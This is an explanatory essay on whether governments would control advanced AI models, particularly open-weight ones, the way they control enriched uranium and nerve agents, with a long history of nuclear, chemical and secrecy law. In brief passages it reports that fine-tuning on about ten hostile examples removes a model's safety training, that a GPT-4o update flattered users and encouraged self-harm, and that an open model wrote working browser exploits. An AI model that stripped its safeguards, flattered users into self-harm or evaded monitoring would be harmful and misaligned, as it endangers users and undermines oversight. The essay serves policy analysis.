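# Whether governments would control advanced AI models, including open-weight models, like nuclear material or chemical weapons

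## Model weights, open release and what controlling a hazardous material involves

Governments let almost nobody own enriched uranium, plutonium or a nerve agent such as sarin. The few who may hold these materials need permission, must keep detailed records and admit inspectors, and risk prosecution if they pass anything on unlawfully. Some people who work on artificial intelligence (AI) argue that the most capable AI models endanger the public on a comparable scale, and that governments should similarly license, track and withhold them. Others answer that such controls would fail or do more harm than good, because a model is a computer file that people can easily copy and nearly all of its uses are ordinary. They disagree most sharply about open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone to download.

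### Weights, and what happens when a developer releases them

A language model, the kind of AI system behind a chatbot, turns a request into an answer through a long series of calculations. The numbers that determine those calculations are called its weights. A developer trains the model on an enormous number of examples, and training adjusts the weights until the outputs come close to what the developer wants. The weights therefore hold whatever the model has learned. Training is the expensive part. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that grew out of a 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park in England. But the trained model is a set of files, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run it.

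Most of the strongest models, including Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's main GPT models, are hosted. The provider keeps the weights on its own computers, and customers send requests through a website, an app or a programming interface. Anyone may download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama or the Chinese families Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi. People often call these models open source, but that term usually overstates how open they are. Lambert (2026), a researcher who builds such models, reserves it in his lecture *Open Language Models* for models whose developers also publish the training data and code.

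Open-weight models are not far behind hosted ones in ability. At the start of December 2026 the strongest open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights the Beijing company Moonshot had published on 4 November. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that a hosted model had first reached Kimi's score on a common index of ability 64 days before Kimi's release. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had appeared. Raschka counts only publicly available models, so the laboratories' unreleased models may well be further ahead. Bengio and colleagues, using a different index, put the hosted models less than a year ahead in February. On either measure, open-weight models will probably be able to do within months what hosted models can do now.

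Releasing a model's weights limits what the developer can do about a fault. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Later that year it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which people now download more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models. If testers had found the same fault in that model, OpenAI could have released a corrected version and asked people to use it, but it could not have replaced the copies they already held.

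Developers also lose the ability to monitor how a model is used once people can download it. The provider of a hosted model can check who its customers are, watch for signs of misuse and close an account. A downloaded model runs on the user's own machine or on rented computers, where the developer can't see it. Hugging Face can delete a model's page, which Bengio and colleagues think would stop many casual wrongdoers, though not a determined one who finds a copy elsewhere. The French company Mistral once released a model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central server from which anyone could remove it. Large models are a little easier for governments to control. The NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, noted in a 2024 report that these models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, where governments can make legal demands of the operator.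 AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reported that Moonshot puts Kimi K3.1 Pro in the three-trillion-parameter class, and few people have the equipment to run a model of that size at home.

Safeguards are measures that stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. Some are filters outside the model that read each request and answer and block the dangerous ones. Anyone who runs the weights on their own computer can leave these filters out. Other safeguards are inside the weights, because the developer has trained the model to refuse certain requests. Further training, usually called fine-tuning, can undo them. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites an experiment in which researchers broke a model's safety training with as few as ten hostile examples, for less than twenty US cents. Casper and colleagues think a user with enough data and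 effort can remove the safeguards from any model, so developers can at best make removal tedious.

Gomes concludes from the ten-example experiment that restricting downloads would not remove the underlying weakness, because the researchers used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service on a hosted model. That is correct, but a provider that sells fine-tuning can inspect customers' training data and shut the service down, and nobody can do either for a file on someone else's hard disk. Theft is a more serious problem for hosted models, because a thief who got the weights would have everything a downloader has. Bengio and colleagues doubt that AI data centres could keep out the best-resourced attackers, although they knew of no publicly confirmed theft as of December 2025.

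Many people want open weights because no one controls them centrally, which is also what worries critics. Open-weight models tend to be cheaper. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the best one scored three points below the best hosted model at 60 per cent of the price. (Mozilla has long advocated open software, but it also reports that developers get open models into production less often than hosted ones.) A hospital that runs a model on its own machines does not have to send patients' records to anybody. Researchers can examine the weights directly, and Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 with making independent safety research possible on a model close to the frontier. People who hold the weights also do not depend on a provider's prices, rules or goodwill. This matters most in countries that could not train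 such a model themselves; Gomes cites a finding that only 30 countries have public cloud centres with the processors AI needs. Farmers in East Africa already diagnose diseased cassava leaves with a model that fits on a phone and works without a signal. Lambert also has a political worry, that without open weights only a few companies would hold a very powerful technology.

### What counts as a risk to the whole public

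In this debate, a risk to the whole public means one that falls on people who never chose to use the model. The most familiar kind is misuse, such as using a model to make a biological or chemical weapon or to break into computer systems that other people depend on. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. They also report that groups associated with states were using AI tools in cyber operations. Open-weight models have some of these abilities too. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026 the Chinese model GLM 5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes.

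Loss of human control occurs when an AI system follows a course that its operators did not intend and cannot stop. It can happen without anyone meaning harm, and Bengio and colleagues class it as a malfunction. Open release affects this risk indirectly, because people who build on a published model inherit its flaws, including any ability to evade monitoring, and the developer cannot make them install a fix.

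The remaining concern is that a hostile state might use a model for its armed forces or intelligence services. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) mentions allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes although the licence forbade it, which suggests that licence conditions do little to prevent misuse once the weights are released. Unlike a lone attacker, a state has its own engineers and money and may build or steal what it cannot download, so withholding weights may only delay it.

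Any of these risks is existential if its worst outcome is human extinction, or a collapse of humanity's prospects from which no later generation could recover. Permanence matters as much as the number of deaths. A cyberattack that cut off a country's electricity for a month would be catastrophic but not existential. An engineered pandemic might be existential, but it might not. When people use the word, they often mean the loss of control over AI systems more capable than their makers.

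A model need not threaten human extinction to be comparable to a hazardous material, although much of the public argument focuses on that risk. Governments have outlawed sarin as a weapon even though nobody thinks it could end the human race. To justify similar treatment, a model would have to threaten mass harm to people who cannot protect themselves, which is still a high bar.

### The six parts of material-style control

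The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540* (2004) comes closest to a common specification. It requires every state to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and the materials for making them, from terrorists and other private groups. It calls for accounting, physical protection, border and export controls and penalties, and it encourages states to draw up control lists. Licences and inspections come from national law and from the nuclear and chemical treaties. The combined system has six parts: a list, a licence, accounting, inspection, border control and penalties.

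All the other controls depend on the list, because a legal duty has to apply to something definite. *Scheduled Toxic Chemicals and Precursors*, a schedule to a 1996 British act, lists sarin by name and gives a registry number for each chemical. Sarin's entry covers a family of related molecules, so a chemist cannot evade the law by swapping one of the specified groups of atoms for another.

A licence then determines who may have the material and for what purpose. The British government's *Chemical Weapons Convention guidance* limits nerve agents and other chemicals in the most dangerous class to research, medical, pharmaceutical and protective purposes, and allows their production only at sites the state has approved. A facility outside the country's main approved site that makes them for protective purposes may produce no more than 10 kilograms a year.

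Accounting is the most laborious part, and American nuclear rules show what it is like from day to day. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Material Control and Accounting of Special Nuclear Material* (1985), the duties begin at a single gram of plutonium or of the uranium isotopes that can fuel a bomb. A company that sends a gram to another company must report the transfer by the close of the next working day, and the receiver has ten days to file its own report. Whoever discovers a loss or theft has one hour to notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. At intervals the staff also measure what is physically on the site and work out the inventory difference:

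ID = (BI + A − R) − EI

The inventory difference is the stock at the beginning of the period (BI) plus what came in (A), minus what went out (R) and the stock that staff measure at the end (EI). Suppose a plant starts with 1,000 grams of uranium, receives 200 and ships 300. It should have 900 grams left. If staff measure only 890, the inventory difference is 10 grams, and a statistical test is used to determine whether measurement error could account for it or the plant has to explain it. This method can detect theft because taking uranium reduces the stock. Someone who steals a model's weights by copying them leaves the originals in place, so the same calculation would show a difference of zero.

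Inspection means that outsiders check whether a site matches its paperwork. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the chemical treaty, visit chemical plants to check whether the operator's declarations are accurate and whether the treaty allows the work done there.

An American company that receives a gram or more of enriched uranium from abroad has to test its weight and enrichment itself and report the results, rather than rely on the sender's figures. Resolution 1540 also calls for controls on exports, goods in transit and end users. A firm that exports a controlled chemical without the required permission should face a fine or a criminal charge. The resolution also requires states to outlaw helping or financing a private group that tries to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

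### Three questions in one

Whether governments would control AI models like nuclear material or chemical weapons depends on three largely independent questions: whether they would consider the models as dangerous, whether they would respond with the same kind of control, and whether that control would reach weights that anyone can download.

How grave a model's risk appears depends largely on what a government compares the model with. The NTIA proposed counting only the marginal risk of a release, meaning the risk it adds beyond that already posed by hosted models, older open-weight models and other technologies such as search engines. The approach is sensible, but it has two weaknesses. Most research on what open-weight models can do uses models already in circulation, so the evidence for restricting one may arrive after its release, as the NTIA conceded. Bengio and colleagues also warn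 that a series of releases, each adding an acceptable amount of risk, can add up to a large increase.

Even a government that found the danger grave could leave the models unregulated and protect the targets instead. For example, it could require companies that make DNA to order to screen requests for dangerous sequences, stockpile vaccines, or pay for repairs to vulnerable software. Gomes would place the controls in the chips that run the models. None of these measures would require a licence to possess the weights.

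A separate difficulty is that a government could license every model hosted on its territory and still have no control over model files that people have already copied abroad. Gomes doubts that any single country could contain such files, and expects restrictions to push users towards unsupervised channels. His evidence is mostly indirect and concerns smuggled AI chips, worth at least 160 million dollars in one American case, and employees who use chatbots their firms have forbidden. Chips are physical goods that customs officers can seize, so if anything the smuggling case understates the problem for weights. But it does not show how many people would bother to find a banned model if a lawful one worked nearly as well.

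Arguments of this kind are a limited guide to what governments would do. Firmer evidence comes from how governments have handled comparable choices about uranium and nerve agents since 1945, about scientific papers and software that might help an attacker, and, in the past few years, about AI models themselves.

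## 1945–1997: how enriched uranium and nerve agents came under control

In August 1945 the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, killing well over 100,000 people. Within a year Congress passed the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, which gave a new federal agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, ownership of all plutonium and enriched uranium in the country. The Commission had to compensate anyone who already owned some. Nobody else could produce these materials or own a plant for producing them, unless the plant was for research and too small to make enough for a bomb in a reasonable time.

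Uranium that had not been enriched got lighter treatment. People could prospect for it and mine it, but once it was out of the ground they needed a licence to sell or receive more than trivial amounts. The Commission could also hand out enriched material for research, medicine or licensed industrial use, provided that no applicant received enough for a weapon. It had to take the material back from anyone who ignored its safety standards or used it for something other than the application described. (The act restricted nuclear information too, which turned out to be a very different problem.)

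The United States hoped to have commercial nuclear power, so the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* let private companies possess nuclear material under licence while the government kept legal title to it. The Atomic Energy Commission set licensing criteria based on the material's form, quantity and intended use. A licensee could not transfer the licence without permission, had to cover the government for any damage, and might have to return the material in a war or national emergency. In practice, power companies leased their fuel from the government.

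That arrangement lasted ten years. Johnson (1964), in *Remarks Upon Signing Bill Permitting Private Ownership of Nuclear Materials*, announced that companies could own nuclear fuel for the first time. The United States gave up its monopoly of ownership after 18 years but still required companies to have a licence to hold the fuel, which suggests that its control depended mostly on licensing.

### From the Baruch Plan to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

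An American law could not stop other countries from building a bomb. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union discussed international control in Moscow in December 1945. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the Soviets had put atomic energy last on a long agenda. Early in 1946, US Under-Secretary of State Dean Acheson worked out what international control would require with a group of consultants led by David Lilienthal, the head of a large public power authority.

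Acheson and Lilienthal did not think inspectors would be enough. HistoryCentral's *Baruch Plan For Atomic Controls Announced* quotes their report, which found "no prospect for security" in a ban that relied on inspection and similar policing. A country that ran its own enrichment plant could switch from reactor fuel to bomb material, and inspectors would always be guessing its intentions. Acheson and Lilienthal proposed that an international authority do the dangerous work itself and leave the safe work to nations. The authority would also do research because, as Los Alamos National Laboratory explains in its account of the report, a body that only enforced rules would not know enough to recognise new threats.

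Bernard Baruch, a financier and President Truman's appointed negotiator, took a revised version to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. In *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he told the delegates that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead". He had added punishments for violators that no great power could veto. The United States would dispose of its bombs in stages, only as each stage of international control took effect. The Soviet Union wanted the bomb banned before it would negotiate about control. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, neither side moved in six months. The Soviet Union abstained from the vote on the plan on 31 December because it was unwilling to give up its veto, and by early 1947 the plan had failed.

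Scholars disagree about why the Baruch Plan failed. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history. In one of these, Zaidi and Dafoe blame growing hostility between the two powers, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. Boudreaux and colleagues stress that the Soviets saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. The Americans would still have had bombs during the early stages of control, when the Soviet Union had none. Soviet papers in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* suggest that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily believe that an agreement was possible or even desirable. If so, a compromise on the veto would probably not have saved the plan. The Soviet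 Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

Britain, France and China also had nuclear weapons by 1964. By then the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other, and neither wanted more countries to gain that power. Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues think a treaty was possible only because of this mutual vulnerability. The preamble to the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, begins with the devastation that a nuclear war would bring to all mankind. Governments began signing the treaty in 1968, and it came into force in 1970.

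The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is an unequal bargain between two groups of states. The five that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 could keep their weapons, but they promised not to help others get them and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Every other member agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons and to let international inspectors check its civil nuclear work. In return, these members kept the right to use nuclear energy and to receive international help with it. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and all three built weapons. North Korea joined, but announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. The treaty has partly failed, since nine states now have nuclear weapons, but President Kennedy had feared in 1963 that there might be 15 to 25 by the 1970s.

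### How nuclear safeguards work

The inspectors work for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in Vienna in 1957. Its checks are called safeguards, and its 2022 glossary explains how they work together.

A state begins by declaring what it has. It sends the agency the design of each nuclear plant, including the layout, the route material takes through it and the accounting procedures. It must send the design of a new plant before any nuclear material arrives, and preferably when the government decides to build. The agency and the state then divide the plant into areas small enough for staff to measure everything that enters or leaves. Operators record each movement, the state reports the totals, and the agency matches one country's reported exports against another's reported imports.

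The agency decides how closely to inspect nuclear material based on the "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make one bomb, allowing for waste. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (uranium in which at least a fifth of the atoms are of that isotope), or 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in uranium below that level. The agency also considers how quickly someone could turn the material into bomb parts. This would take seven to ten days for plutonium metal and one to three months for plutonium in used reactor fuel, so stocks of separated metal need more frequent inspections.

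The IAEA's significant quantities are partly political. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, points out that they are not the minimum amounts needed for a bomb and that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium. If the IAEA adopted that figure, it would need to inspect about twice as often, and its member states already underfund it.

At the end of each accounting period the operator works out the inventory difference, as American plants do. The IAEA calls it "material unaccounted for" (MUF), and inspectors compare it with the likely error in the measurements. Take a plant that extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel. It starts the year with 100 kilograms, receives 800 and ships 790, and at the end the staff measure 104:

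MUF = (100 + 800 − 790) − 104 = 6 kg

The IAEA expects a standard deviation of about 1 per cent when a plant of this type closes its balance. For the 800 kilograms that passed through, that is 8 kilograms, so a gap of 6 kilograms is well within ordinary error and can't be called theft. But 8 kilograms is also what the IAEA calls a significant quantity. If inspectors raised the alarm only at a gap so large that measurement error alone would produce it one time in twenty, their threshold would be 1.645 × 8, or about 13 kilograms. The alarm would then go off only about one time in four if someone had stolen a full 8 kilograms.

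Enrichment plants are easier to check. Their expected error is 0.2 per cent, so 800 kilograms of uranium would give a standard deviation of 1.6 kilograms, against a significant quantity of 25 kilograms. A plutonium plant can also take stock more often. A monthly balance would cover about 67 kilograms, and at the same 1 per cent error the standard deviation would fall to 0.67 kilograms. Inspectors would almost certainly notice the loss of 8 kilograms at once. But a thief could take 0.67 kilograms a month, stay within the error each time and have a significant quantity after a year, unless inspectors noticed that the balances kept coming up short.

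Because accounting has this weakness, the agency also watches the material directly. Inspectors put seals on containers and doors. Some are metal with unique markings, and others run a fibre-optic loop through the lock and record every time it opens. Cameras and radiation detectors monitor the material when no inspector is present. Staff sometimes break a seal by accident, so when inspectors find a broken one, they measure the material again to check whether any is missing. They also compare the plant's records with the state's reports, count and weigh items, and send samples to a laboratory in Austria. They wipe surfaces with cotton cloths, because single particles of uranium or plutonium can reveal work that the state never declared.

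The safeguards system was poor at detecting nuclear work that states did not declare. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq, an NPT member under safeguards, had run a large secret nuclear weapons programme, partly at sites next to the ones they visited. The IAEA began to redesign its methods in 1993, and in 1997 it adopted the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places. States have to accept it separately.

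The five recognised nuclear powers choose which of their facilities the International Atomic Energy Agency can inspect. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, the agency's findings for those countries covered only selected facilities, and its findings for India, Israel and Pakistan covered only the specific items under safeguards. Nearly all the material in nuclear weapons is therefore outside the safeguards system.

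### The Chemical Weapons Convention

Poison gas killed some 90,000 soldiers in the First World War. Governments responded in 1925 with the Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of chemical weapons but let states make and keep them. German chemists looking for insecticides discovered the first nerve agents in the 1930s, and during the Cold War the United States and the Soviet Union stockpiled tens of thousands of tonnes of chemical agents. Iraq used mustard gas and nerve agents against Iran in the 1980s, and in 1988 it killed several thousand people with chemical weapons in the Kurdish town of Halabja. Two years later the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop producing chemical weapons and destroy most of their stocks. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and came into force in April 1997. Unlike the NPT, it has the same rules for all members, who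 must all destroy their chemical weapons.

A ban on every chemical that can kill would close much of the chemical industry. The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts the chemicals of most concern into three schedules by how dangerous they are and how much industry needs them.

| Schedule | Examples | When a plant must declare | When routine inspection applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: little or no civil use | Sarin, VX, mustard gas, ricin | All permitted production, except in laboratories making under 100 g a year for research, medicine or pharmaceuticals | All declared facilities |
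| 2: some civil use | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and dyes and one step from mustard gas | Above 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne a year, depending on the chemical | Above 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes |
| 3: large civil use | Phosgene, used to make plastics; hydrogen cyanide | Above 30 tonnes a year | Above 200 tonnes |

A country may hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals at any time, and may transfer them only to another member, for permitted purposes. The other two schedules have no such limit. Phosgene caused most of the gas deaths of the First World War, yet a manufacturer may produce thousands of tonnes of it if it reports the production and lets inspectors in. Inspectors give at least two days' notice before visiting a Schedule 2 plant and five days' notice before visiting a Schedule 3 plant, where they normally stay no longer than 24 hours. Plants that make more than 200 tonnes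 a year of other organic chemicals must also be declared, because many could switch to making more dangerous chemicals.

Any member can also demand a short-notice challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory. No member did so in the convention's first 25 years, despite some serious accusations, so it is hard to know how well these inspections would work.

The schedules determine who has to report, but the convention defines chemical weapons more broadly. Any toxic chemical, or any ingredient for one, is a chemical weapon unless someone holds it for a permitted purpose and in a type and amount that fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research and protection against chemical attack. Chlorine is on none of the schedules, and cities put it in drinking water. Investigators from the convention's inspectorate concluded that a Syrian helicopter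 dropped two cylinders of it on the town of Douma in 2018, killing 43 people. Used that way, the chlorine was a chemical weapon. A new nerve agent that is on none of the schedules is illegal under the same definition.

The purpose rule covers chemicals that are missing from a list, but compliance is harder to verify. Inspectors can identify sarin with an instrument, whereas they have to infer a purpose from quantities, equipment and paperwork. Often the evidence is conclusive only after an attack.

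### What a possessor is presumed to know

Controls like these also depend on what prosecutors have to prove. American criminal law normally requires them to prove a guilty mind, but courts make an exception for public welfare offences, which concern things that plainly endanger the public, such as narcotics or corrosive acid. A person who knows he has such a thing can be guilty even if he didn't know the rule he broke.

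In *United States v. International Minerals & Chemical Corp.* (1971), a company had shipped sulphuric and hydrofluosilicic acid across state lines without writing "corrosive liquid" on the shipping papers. The law punished anyone who "knowingly" violated the shipping regulations. The Supreme Court held that prosecutors had to prove the company knew it was shipping dangerous acid, but not that it knew about the regulation. A shipper who honestly thought the tanks held distilled water would have had a defence. Justice Douglas wrote that dangerous products are so likely to be regulated that anyone who knows they have them must be presumed to know about the regulation. He doubted that the same presumption could apply to products such as pencils or dental floss.

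The Court reasoned similarly that year in *United States v. Freed*, a case about a man with unregistered hand grenades. Prosecutors had to show that he knew they were grenades, but not that he knew they were unregistered. Douglas wrote that hardly anyone would be surprised to learn that possessing hand grenades is not an innocent act.

*Staples v. United States* (1994) set a limit by requiring the government to prove that Harold Staples knew his rifle could fire automatically. Police had found the rifle in his home with parts altered to allow automatic fire, which made it a machine gun that he should have registered. Staples testified that it had never fired automatically for him and that he did not know it could. The Court decided the case by seven votes to two. Justice Thomas wrote that guns are dangerous, but that Americans have owned them lawfully for so long and so commonly that possession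 alone does not alert an owner to strict regulation. He also thought a penalty of up to ten years in prison was too harsh for someone who might have made an innocent mistake.

The presumption therefore applies only to dangerous articles that people do not ordinarily keep. Grenades and nerve agents meet that test, but rifles do not, and it would be hard to argue that a computer file millions of people have downloaded does. These decisions interpreted particular statutes, however, and Congress could state more explicitly what a possessor has to know.

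### The conditions under which control succeeded

Four conditions might explain why governments were able to control enriched uranium and nerve agents: people had already seen these materials cause mass harm, making them required something scarce and detectable, few producers made them, and the great powers wanted them controlled. The historical evidence is stronger for some of these conditions than for others.

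Visible harm helped bring these materials under control, but it was not enough by itself. Congress acted on enriched uranium within a year of Hiroshima, and Japan made it a crime to possess sarin only in April 1995, a month after the cult Aum Shinrikyo released it on the Tokyo subway and killed 13 people. But states took about eighty years after the gas attacks of the First World War to outlaw possession of chemical weapons, and Baruch's offer failed even though he made it less than a year after Hiroshima.

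Scarcity explains the control of enriched uranium much better than the control of nerve agents. Natural uranium is fairly common, but enriching it takes large plants and rare skills, and instruments can detect the product's radiation. Iraq still hid its programme for years. The ingredients of nerve agents are ordinary industrial chemicals, and Aum Shinrikyo bought what it needed through front companies. The Chemical Weapons Convention therefore monitors large flows of chemicals and bans them according to their purpose, which works better against governments with factories than against a small group with a laboratory.

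The number of producers also differs. In 1946 the American government was the only producer of enriched uranium in the country, so it could control the supply directly. More producers emerged later. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, and exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate their restrictions. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) gives between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide for each of the dual-use goods on the group's list, which is still a manageable number. The chemical treaty covers thousands of plants, which suggests that having few producers makes control easier but is not essential, at least where the industry cooperates. Large chemical companies supported the treaty, partly because they did not want their products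 associated with weapons.

Agreement among the great powers is the best-supported explanation for why controls succeeded. The Baruch Plan failed in 1946 because Washington and Moscow wanted different things, even though the harm was recent, the material was scarce and only one country was making bombs. By 1968 they both wanted to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, and in 1990 they agreed on chemical weapons, when they held most of the world's stockpile and had little military use for it. Three cases are too few to settle the matter, and a shared interest in limiting other countries' weapons did not require either power to give up its own nuclear arsenal. That interest also developed slowly, and four more countries built the bomb in the 22 years between Baruch's speech and the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

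## 1946–2012: attempts to restrict dangerous knowledge

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 restricted both the uranium and plutonium used in nuclear weapons and information about the weapons. Many of the physicists who had built the bomb thought restricting the information would be futile. They hired the Ad Council to tell the public that there was "no secret", the historian Wellerstein (2022) recounts in *Can Trump Just Declare Nuclear Secrets Unclassified?*. Scientists had published the discovery of fission before the war, so any country with good physicists and enough money could work out the rest.

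Senator Brien McMahon's first draft of the law largely followed their advice. It left the science open and relied on the existing espionage law to protect specific weapon designs. Early in 1946, General Leslie Groves, head of the wartime bomb project, leaked news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada. McMahon's committee then replaced the section on disseminating information with one on controlling it.

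### Secret from the moment it exists

The final act created a legal category called Restricted Data, which covered all data about making or using atomic weapons, producing the material for them, or using that material to generate power. According to the Energy Department's Office of Nuclear and National Security Information, this act split the American secrecy system in two. The two parts still work differently.

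Most government secrets become secret when an official classifies them under rules that the president issues. Information that fits the definition of Restricted Data falls under the act as soon as anyone produces it, without an official's decision, so people call it "born secret" or "born classified". An official can recognise Restricted Data in a document or release it but, as Quist explains in *Security Classification of Information*, cannot add anything to the category. Congress wanted to stop the Atomic Energy Commission from extending its own powers, so it made the category as wide as possible at the start and let the Commission only shrink it.

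The rule applies to private citizens too. A physicist who designed a nuclear weapon at home, without seeing any government documents, could go to prison for showing the design to a colleague. Until 1969, the maximum penalty for some offences was death. Quist notes that the government could also forbid people without a security clearance from keeping their own work.

In practice, officials usually asked people to cooperate. In 1950 *Scientific American* cut several sentences from an article on the hydrogen bomb at the Commission's request and destroyed 3,000 printed copies. In the 1960s four companies stopped private research on uranium enrichment, also at the Commission's request. Prosecutors could charge spies under the older Espionage Act, as they did with Julius and Ethel Rosenberg. The government therefore had little reason to test the born-secret rule in court against a private citizen,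 and it did not do so for 33 years.

### The Progressive case

According to Secrecy News (2021), the physicist Hans Bethe thought that the basic idea of the atomic bomb had never been secret but that the hydrogen bomb involved "a real secret to protect". In 1978 *The Progressive*, a small left-wing monthly, asked the journalist Howard Morland to write about secrecy in nuclear weapons production. Morland had an economics degree, a few undergraduate science courses and no security clearance. Over six months he read public sources, toured weapons plants with official permission, interviewed staff and pieced together how a hydrogen bomb works. He and his editors believed that secrecy did little to keep citizens safe but kept them out of the debate about nuclear weapons.

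In February 1979 the magazine sent the article to the Department of Energy for fact-checking. Officials replied that much of it was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those parts. The editors refused, and on 8 March the government sued to stop publication.

American courts rarely grant such an order, called a prior restraint. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop two newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin nevertheless granted a preliminary injunction. Judge Robert Warren distinguished the case from the Pentagon Papers, which were historical, because Morland was describing a current weapon and Congress had passed a law against disclosing this kind of information.

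Warren accepted that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb from the article alone, because the work takes a large industry and many skilled scientists. But he thought the article might spare a medium-sized country some false starts. Only five countries had the weapon 26 years after the first American test. The magazine argued that Morland had used public sources, and Warren answered that choosing and combining the right facts had taken skill.

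Warren's main argument was what he called the "disparity of risk". If he wrongly stopped the article, the country would lose some press freedom, which a later court could restore, whereas wrongly allowing it might lead to a nuclear war, which nobody could reverse. The argument is powerful when the danger is real, but it holds only if silencing one magazine would reduce that danger. Warren had some reason to doubt that, since a freelance journalist had just worked out the design in six months. He was also reluctant to rule at all, and first offered the two sides a panel of weapons scientists, journalists and a lawyer to mediate, but they did not reach an agreement.

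The injunction lasted six months, during which much of the information came out anyway. A researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found a detailed government report on hydrogen bombs on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos. Warren ruled that officials had declassified it by mistake and that the mistake did not make it public. Scientists at another government laboratory complained in a letter to a senator that the government's court statements had confirmed Morland's design. The Department of Energy classified the letter, but a student newspaper in Berkeley printed it. Then Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer who collected information about nuclear weapons as a hobby, described his own design in a letter to another senator without having seen Morland's article.

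A newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, published Hansen's letter on 16 September 1979, and the government abandoned its case. The Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal, *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), on 1 October. *The Progressive* ran the article in its November issue, and the Justice Department announced a year later that it would not prosecute anyone.

The government dropped the case before an appeal court could decide whether it may stop a citizen from publishing a weapon design worked out from public sources. Wellerstein thinks the appeal judges were leaning towards finding the born-secret rule unconstitutional, but the rule is still law. He also argues that suing to stop publication tells everyone the information is correct. Morland's account is now the standard public picture of a hydrogen bomb. It is unknown whether it helped any government build one, and experts dispute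 whether any country beyond the original five has done so since 1979.

### Encryption as a munition

Encryption, unlike a hydrogen bomb design, is useful to many people outside weapons programmes. It scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it, and by the 1990s banks, companies and ordinary internet users all needed it. American intelligence agencies worried that foreign armies, terrorists and drug smugglers would use it too. The State Department kept encryption software on its list of munitions, so exporters needed a licence for it, as they did for missiles.

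Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, whose source code filled fewer than four pages. He had written it partly to make fun of the rules, which controlled encryption but not a common type of mathematical function that programmers could easily turn into encryption. The State Department told him that he needed a licence to publish the program, and also to publish instructions in English and an academic paper about the method. Bernstein sued the department, which later said that he didn't need a licence for the paper.

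In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), the federal appeals court for the western states (the Ninth Circuit) ruled two to one in Bernstein's favour. Judge Betty Fletcher wrote that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas, much as economists use graphs. The government argued that it was regulating only what the code could do. Fletcher replied that expression keeps its constitutional protection even if it also has a function. She found the licensing system unlawful because officials could refuse a licence on vague grounds, could delay indefinitely once an application reached the president, and did not have to defend a refusal in court.

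The ruling was narrower than people sometimes suggest. Fletcher expressly gave no opinion on object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, although *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal study of how the United States might restrict AI, says the Ninth Circuit denied it protection. The government also never claimed that publishing Snuffle would put the country in immediate danger, so the court did not have to weigh the kind of threat that had persuaded Warren. The court's judges soon withdrew the opinion, voting in September 1999 to rehear the case (*Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, 1999). The rehearing never took place, because the government changed the rules.

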